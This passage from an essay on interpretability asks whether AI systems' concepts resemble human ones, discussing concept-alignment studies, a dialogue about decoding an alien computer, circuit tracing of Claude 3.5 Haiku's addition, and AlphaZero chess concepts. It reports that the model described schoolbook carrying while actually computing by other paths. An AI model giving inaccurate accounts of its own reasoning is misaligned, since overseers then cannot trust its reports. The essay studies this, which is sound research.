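We can at least check whether the concepts of existing AI systems resemble ours. Du, Fu and colleagues did this for 1,854 natural objects in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. They collected 4.7 million judgments in which a model picked the odd one out of three objects. Given a cup, a mug and a hammer, for example, we would expect it to pick the hammer. From these choices they computed 66 numbers for each object, so that objects the models treated as similar got similar numbers.

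The objects fell into groups much like the ones people form, and the researchers could say what each of the 66 dimensions was about. The numbers also matched patterns of activity in regions of the human brain that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts share fundamental similarities with ours but are not identical. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text develop a structure of concepts that predicts human judgments and matches brain activity.

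This partly supports the favorable case of the coffee cup, but judging that a cup is more like a mug than a hammer is only a small part of having the concept. A twin also has to lead to the same further thoughts when something new comes up, and odd-one-out judgments don't test that.

Language models seem to lack some parts of our concepts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, but not on those that do. For a coffee cup, the missing features would include its warmth and how it feels to lift, which a person uses to decide how to carry it.

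If AI concepts move away from ours as systems become more capable, larger models should resemble us less. Two 2026 studies don't show this, but their results differ on whether larger models resemble us more. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, 5 models and 20 people rated 766 words on 10 dimensions of meaning. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, though not on every dimension, and size accounted for only about 16% of the variation in similarity. *The Grounding Gap* compares what people and 21 models associate with abstract concepts. Every model matched people far less closely than people matched each other, and larger models were not reliably closer. The models resembled one another, so they may be closer to twins of each other than of us.

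Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had people and four models rate 240 sentences from dialogues for sarcasm, humor, slang and other traits. On the surface, the models' ratings agreed strongly with people's, but the patterns of similarity among the sentences differed, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang. Within one family of models, size made little difference. Such surface agreement could make an observer overrate a twin, as the $20 and $100 items did.

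Some evidence also bears on whether AI systems converge with each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that as neural networks grow, their internal representations become more alike because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. If that were right, it would favor Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that well-understood structures take the same form in any mind. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that they found a network's size can inflate the similarity scores. When they corrected for this using scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the trend toward overall similarity disappeared. Larger networks still agreed more about which items are close neighbors, but not about how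 far apart those items are. Two networks might both place "mug" and "glass" nearest to "cup" but differ on how near they are.

None of these studies identified ideas that an AI has and humans lack, so they don't test Benson-Tilsen's argument directly. He doubts that language models have many such ideas. In comments from October 2025 or earlier, collected in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, he says that if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, he would take it as a sign that much more powerful AI was near. A single new definition wouldn't impress him, because a simple script could print a long list of definitions in topology, and a few would probably be new and useful. AI systems have produced many more original results in mathematics since then, although a proof of an old conjecture doesn't necessarily contain a new concept.

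The comments keep the premise of his 2023 argument, that a highly capable mind has a source of knowledge that involves "deep change". If he is right that language models mostly lack such a source, we should expect them to resemble us, since they learned their concepts from human writing. Their resemblance would then tell us little about an AI that finds its own concepts.

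## Reading a machine from outside or rebuilding its ideas: an alien computer, addition and chess

If an AI uses an idea that we lack, we have no twin of it to think with. We can study the machine from outside and try to describe what it does, or we can try to come up with the idea ourselves. Benson-Tilsen argued for the second approach in an April 2024 dialogue about an alien computer. Research on a language model that adds and a program that plays chess gives some indication of how much we can learn from each approach.

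### A hash table seen from its memory

In the dialogue, explorers of a ruined alien civilization find a working computer. They can watch its memory changing, but they can't use a screen or keyboard or read any code. The computer's program is built around a data structure (a way of arranging information in memory) that no human knows. Two speakers, Red and Blue, discuss how anyone could come to understand it. To make the problem concrete, they imagine a person called Green who has never heard of hash tables or anything like them and is faced with an ordinary computer that uses one.

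A hash table stores each item in a place calculated from the item, so the program can find it again without searching. Suppose an office stores the phone extensions of Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose staff numbers are 12, 13 and 24. The memory has ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. The program multiplies a staff number by a number called the seed and puts the entry in the slot given by the tens digit of the result. If that slot is full, it uses the next free one.

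With a seed of 3, Ana's 12 becomes 36, so she goes in slot 3. Ben's 13 becomes 39, which also gives slot 3, so he moves to slot 4. Cleo's 24 becomes 72, so she goes in slot 7. With a seed of 7, the results are 84, 91 and 168, and nobody has to move.

| Slot | Seed 3 | Seed 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ana | empty |
| 4 | Ben | empty |
| 6 | empty | Cleo |
| 7 | Cleo | empty |
| 8 | empty | Ana |
| 9 | empty | Ben |

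To look up Ben with a seed of 3, the program works out 39 again, checks slot 3, finds staff number 12 there instead of 13, and tries slot 4. This takes about as long in a table of millions as in a table of three, if enough slots are empty.

The two columns hold the same data but have no filled slot in common, and Ben collides with Ana in only one of them. Green sees only which slots fill up. Green might notice that slot 4 tends to fill after slot 3, but that pattern disappears when the seed changes. Real hash tables are much harder to read from outside because their formulas scramble the data more thoroughly, the programming language Python can pick a new seed each time a program starts, and the table may sit in a different part of memory.

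One commenter complained that this makes the puzzle unfair, since people design hash functions to be hard to reverse. Benson-Tilsen answered that someone who, unlike Green, knew what to look for could still tell from the memory what was going on, for example by spotting collisions and the resizing of the table when it outgrows its space.

### Getting Green to invent it

Blue mostly suggests looking for patterns in the memory and testing guesses against them. Red wants advice that would speed Green up without giving away the answer, and that would also work for the alien structure, which nobody can explain to us. He offers a hint: people in the year 3000 will call the alien structure "J-trees", although nobody will ever have decoded the alien computer. Blue works out that humans must have invented J-trees independently, because they were useful for something people did with computers.

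So Green should go away and do demanding work with computers. This advice can be more or less specific. "Do hard things" gives almost no help. Asking Green to apply a slow calculation to a long list full of duplicates, without calculating the same result twice, nearly reveals the idea of a hash table. A suggestion between these extremes is to program a computer to be very useful to a large business or a scientific project, for which Green would probably need something like a hash table.

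Blue objects that Green could run an automated search for a program that does the job, and the program might contain a hash table that Green never understands. Developers of modern AI are in much the same position, because they train their systems rather than writing out the methods the systems end up using. Red agrees and adds that Green also has to care whether the ideas make sense.

He gives three signs of understanding that go beyond predicting the next state of the memory. We can rebuild the hash table from scratch without the recordings. We can use its ideas elsewhere, such as to invent a different data structure or recognize a hash table that looks unlike the first. And we can explain it to another person in a few paragraphs so that they can predict it too.

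Red's real interest is in minds. He thinks that looking for the structure of thought in the firing of neurons is like looking for an operating system in the flickering of a computer's memory. We can watch our own minds from the inside, so he recommends thinking well, observing how we do it, changing how we do it and seeing what happens. Swapping a car's parts for others helps us understand them in the same way. The changes matter because much of human thinking is the same in everyone, and it is hard to notice what a part does if it never varies.

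The dialogue's advice looks like a way to get a twin when we don't already have one, though the dialogue doesn't mention gemini modeling. If Green invents a hash table because some program needs fast lookups, Green's version has the same job as the mystery computer's, in surroundings that let it do that job. Green can then work out what happens when the table fills up without watching the computer's memory.

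This works only if the same need leads to the same invention. Green might instead keep the list sorted and find entries by repeatedly halving it, as we do with a paper dictionary. That is also fast, but it isn't a hash table. Doing the work ourselves gives us candidate ideas, but we need outside evidence to choose between them. Green would have to go back to the memory to see which idea fits, much as we needed the green bananas to work out which belief to attribute to Alice.

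### Is ordinary science too slow?

Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues had already automated a small part of Green's task. *Digging For Data Structures* describes their system, Laika, which finds data structures in a snapshot of a program's memory. It works because memory usually contains many copies of a few templates. In the office example, such a system might detect that every filled slot holds a staff number followed by an extension. That would be useful, but it wouldn't explain why Ben is in slot 4. Laika's designers also knew what data structures were before they started.

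A theoretical neuroscientist objected in the comments that careful observation makes a later theory easier to find. Naturalists before Darwin had the wrong explanations, but they gave him concepts such as "species" and "finch". Without them, he would have had a much harder time working from raw sightings of birds. The commenter had found the study of language useful in the same way. Benson-Tilsen replied that he worries about speed. He could imagine linguistics being among the best approaches for a 300-year effort, but not for a 30-year one. He also suspects that people study whatever is easy to describe, which tends to be some distance from the core of what they want to understand.

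Dmitry Vaintrob agrees with the dialogue "only about 50%". In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, he points out that physics was an alien computer too, and that people decoded it mostly by ordinary science. After Max Planck introduced packets of energy in 1900, physicists spent 25 years on a patchwork of allowed and forbidden orbits, which fitted many of the measurements but which everyone admitted didn't make sense. Werner Heisenberg then built a better theory out of its tables of numbers. Vaintrob thinks sloppy ideas can lead to the right theory by many routes.

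Replies to his post suggest that physics may be an unusually favorable case, because it offers almost unlimited data and quick checks, and physicists can often understand a large system from its parts. Biologists understand single neurons fairly well but groups of them badly. Another reply points out, however, that people who study neural networks have even more data and easier checks. Unlike Green, they can also change the activations inside a network and see what it does next.

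### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used that advantage to study how one of them adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, doesn't add the way most of us learned to. We learned to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. It is natural to assume that a language model that answers "95" did the same.

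They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a substitute for parts of the model, built from "features" that often correspond to something a person can recognize, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They then trace which features activate which others on the way to an answer. Because the substitute is imperfect, they check the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

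For 36 + 59, the trace showed two parallel paths. In the first, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The second handles only last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Like many people, the model has learned the table of one-digit sums, but this account includes no step for carrying a 1.

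When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how it computed the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by whatever method training happened to produce.

A person who relied on a twin of the schoolbook method would therefore have been wrong about how the model adds, and asking the model would have made them more confident. Testing its answers wouldn't have helped either, since both methods give 95. The methods can produce the same wrong answer too. If the rough path had landed near 88, we would expect 85, the closest number ending in 5, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. But the two methods can fail on different sums. A bad rough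 estimate could still spoil the model's answer to 31 + 54, where a pupil has nothing to carry.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This is good evidence that the feature's label is accurate, at least in this case.

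Our own way of thinking is sometimes a better guide to the model's. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person thinks of Texas and then of Austin. The model also goes through Texas, alongside a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced its Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The correct answers "95" and "Austin" couldn't have shown us that our own method was a good guide for the capital but a poor one for the addition.

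The addition result also counts against a remark in Benson-Tilsen's dialogue, where Red says that someone who goes away and learns addition will understand much of what happens inside a calculator. We all know addition, but we couldn't work out from that how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. We knew only what the model had to get right, which narrows down the possible methods a good deal but leaves more than one.

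But the study's task was much easier than Green's. The researchers already had the ideas of rough size and last digits, so they could recognize them in the trace. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. They also can't interpret the part of the model's activity that falls outside the features. If a model used an idea that nobody had thought of, we might see its features switch on and have no name for them.

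After reading the description, we can add 36 and 59 the model's way. We estimate "about 92", note that the sum of 6 and 9 ends in 5, and settle on 95. So a description from outside can give us at least a partial twin when the description is made of ideas we already have.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a harder test, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and may use ideas that no player has. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the program's activations. This supports Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that some structures take the same form in any mind that understands a subject well.

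But the resemblance may weaken in a network's deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

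Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and teach them to grandmasters. Their 2025 version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and represents it as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. *The Story So Far*, an overview of interpretability methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains such directions using an AI with three neurons. If the neurons' activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the AI is thinking of cats, those three numbers give the "cat" direction.

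The researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences to find unknown chess concepts, because nobody could collect examples of those in this way. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations when it chooses a move. The researchers took the one it rated best and some that it rejected. They then looked for a direction in the activations, given by a vector *v*, such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at matching steps of the preferred and rejected lines. For example, if the activations are (2, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) in the rejected one, the vector (1, 0, 0) works, because it gives 2 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one. The method favors vectors with few nonzero numbers, to leave out anything irrelevant. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

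The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. They counted a concept as teachable if seeing example positions helped another AI learn to play similar ones. A random vector wouldn't have helped. They counted a concept as new if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in grandmasters' games. This second check is indirect, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play might pass it.

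In one example, White's queen and rooks are attacking Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece on that side of the board and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say it is hard to name concepts like this without oversimplifying them.

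In the human study, four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, solved puzzles built from the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles built from the same concepts. Their choices matched AlphaZero's more often after the teaching than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If the three phases were equally long, each score covered 12 to 16 puzzles, and one extra correct answer would raise it by 6 to 8 percentage points. The researchers used random examples as a comparison for the AI student, but they describe no similar comparison for the grandmasters. Some of the improvement might have come from practice, easier puzzles in the last phase, or learning that AlphaZero often plays quiet, surprising moves. A group that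 studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped separate these effects from the effect of learning the concepts.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters gained twins of AlphaZero's concepts. They were well placed to, because they know chess well enough to give a new idea much of the context it needs. They also did better on positions they hadn't seen, which is a limited form of Red's second sign, using an idea elsewhere. But a rule of thumb such as "before attacking, look for a regrouping move on the other side" might have produced the same scores. A player with a twin should be able to tell when the plan fails, rather than using it in too many positions as a player with only the rule would.

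Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how it connects concepts with positions. People learn which ideas usually matter in which positions, and AlphaZero has developed its own connections. If so, the grandmasters may mainly have become willing to use familiar concepts where they had been trained not to, rather than learned a new one. That could still make them more like twins of AlphaZero in those positions, because what an idea leads to depends partly on when it comes to mind.

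Harder puzzles could help settle this. The researchers could include positions that seem to call for a concept but where AlphaZero rejects the plan, and see whether the grandmasters reject it too. They could also ask each grandmaster to compose a new position that calls for the concept, and to teach the concept to a colleague who has never seen AlphaZero's solutions.
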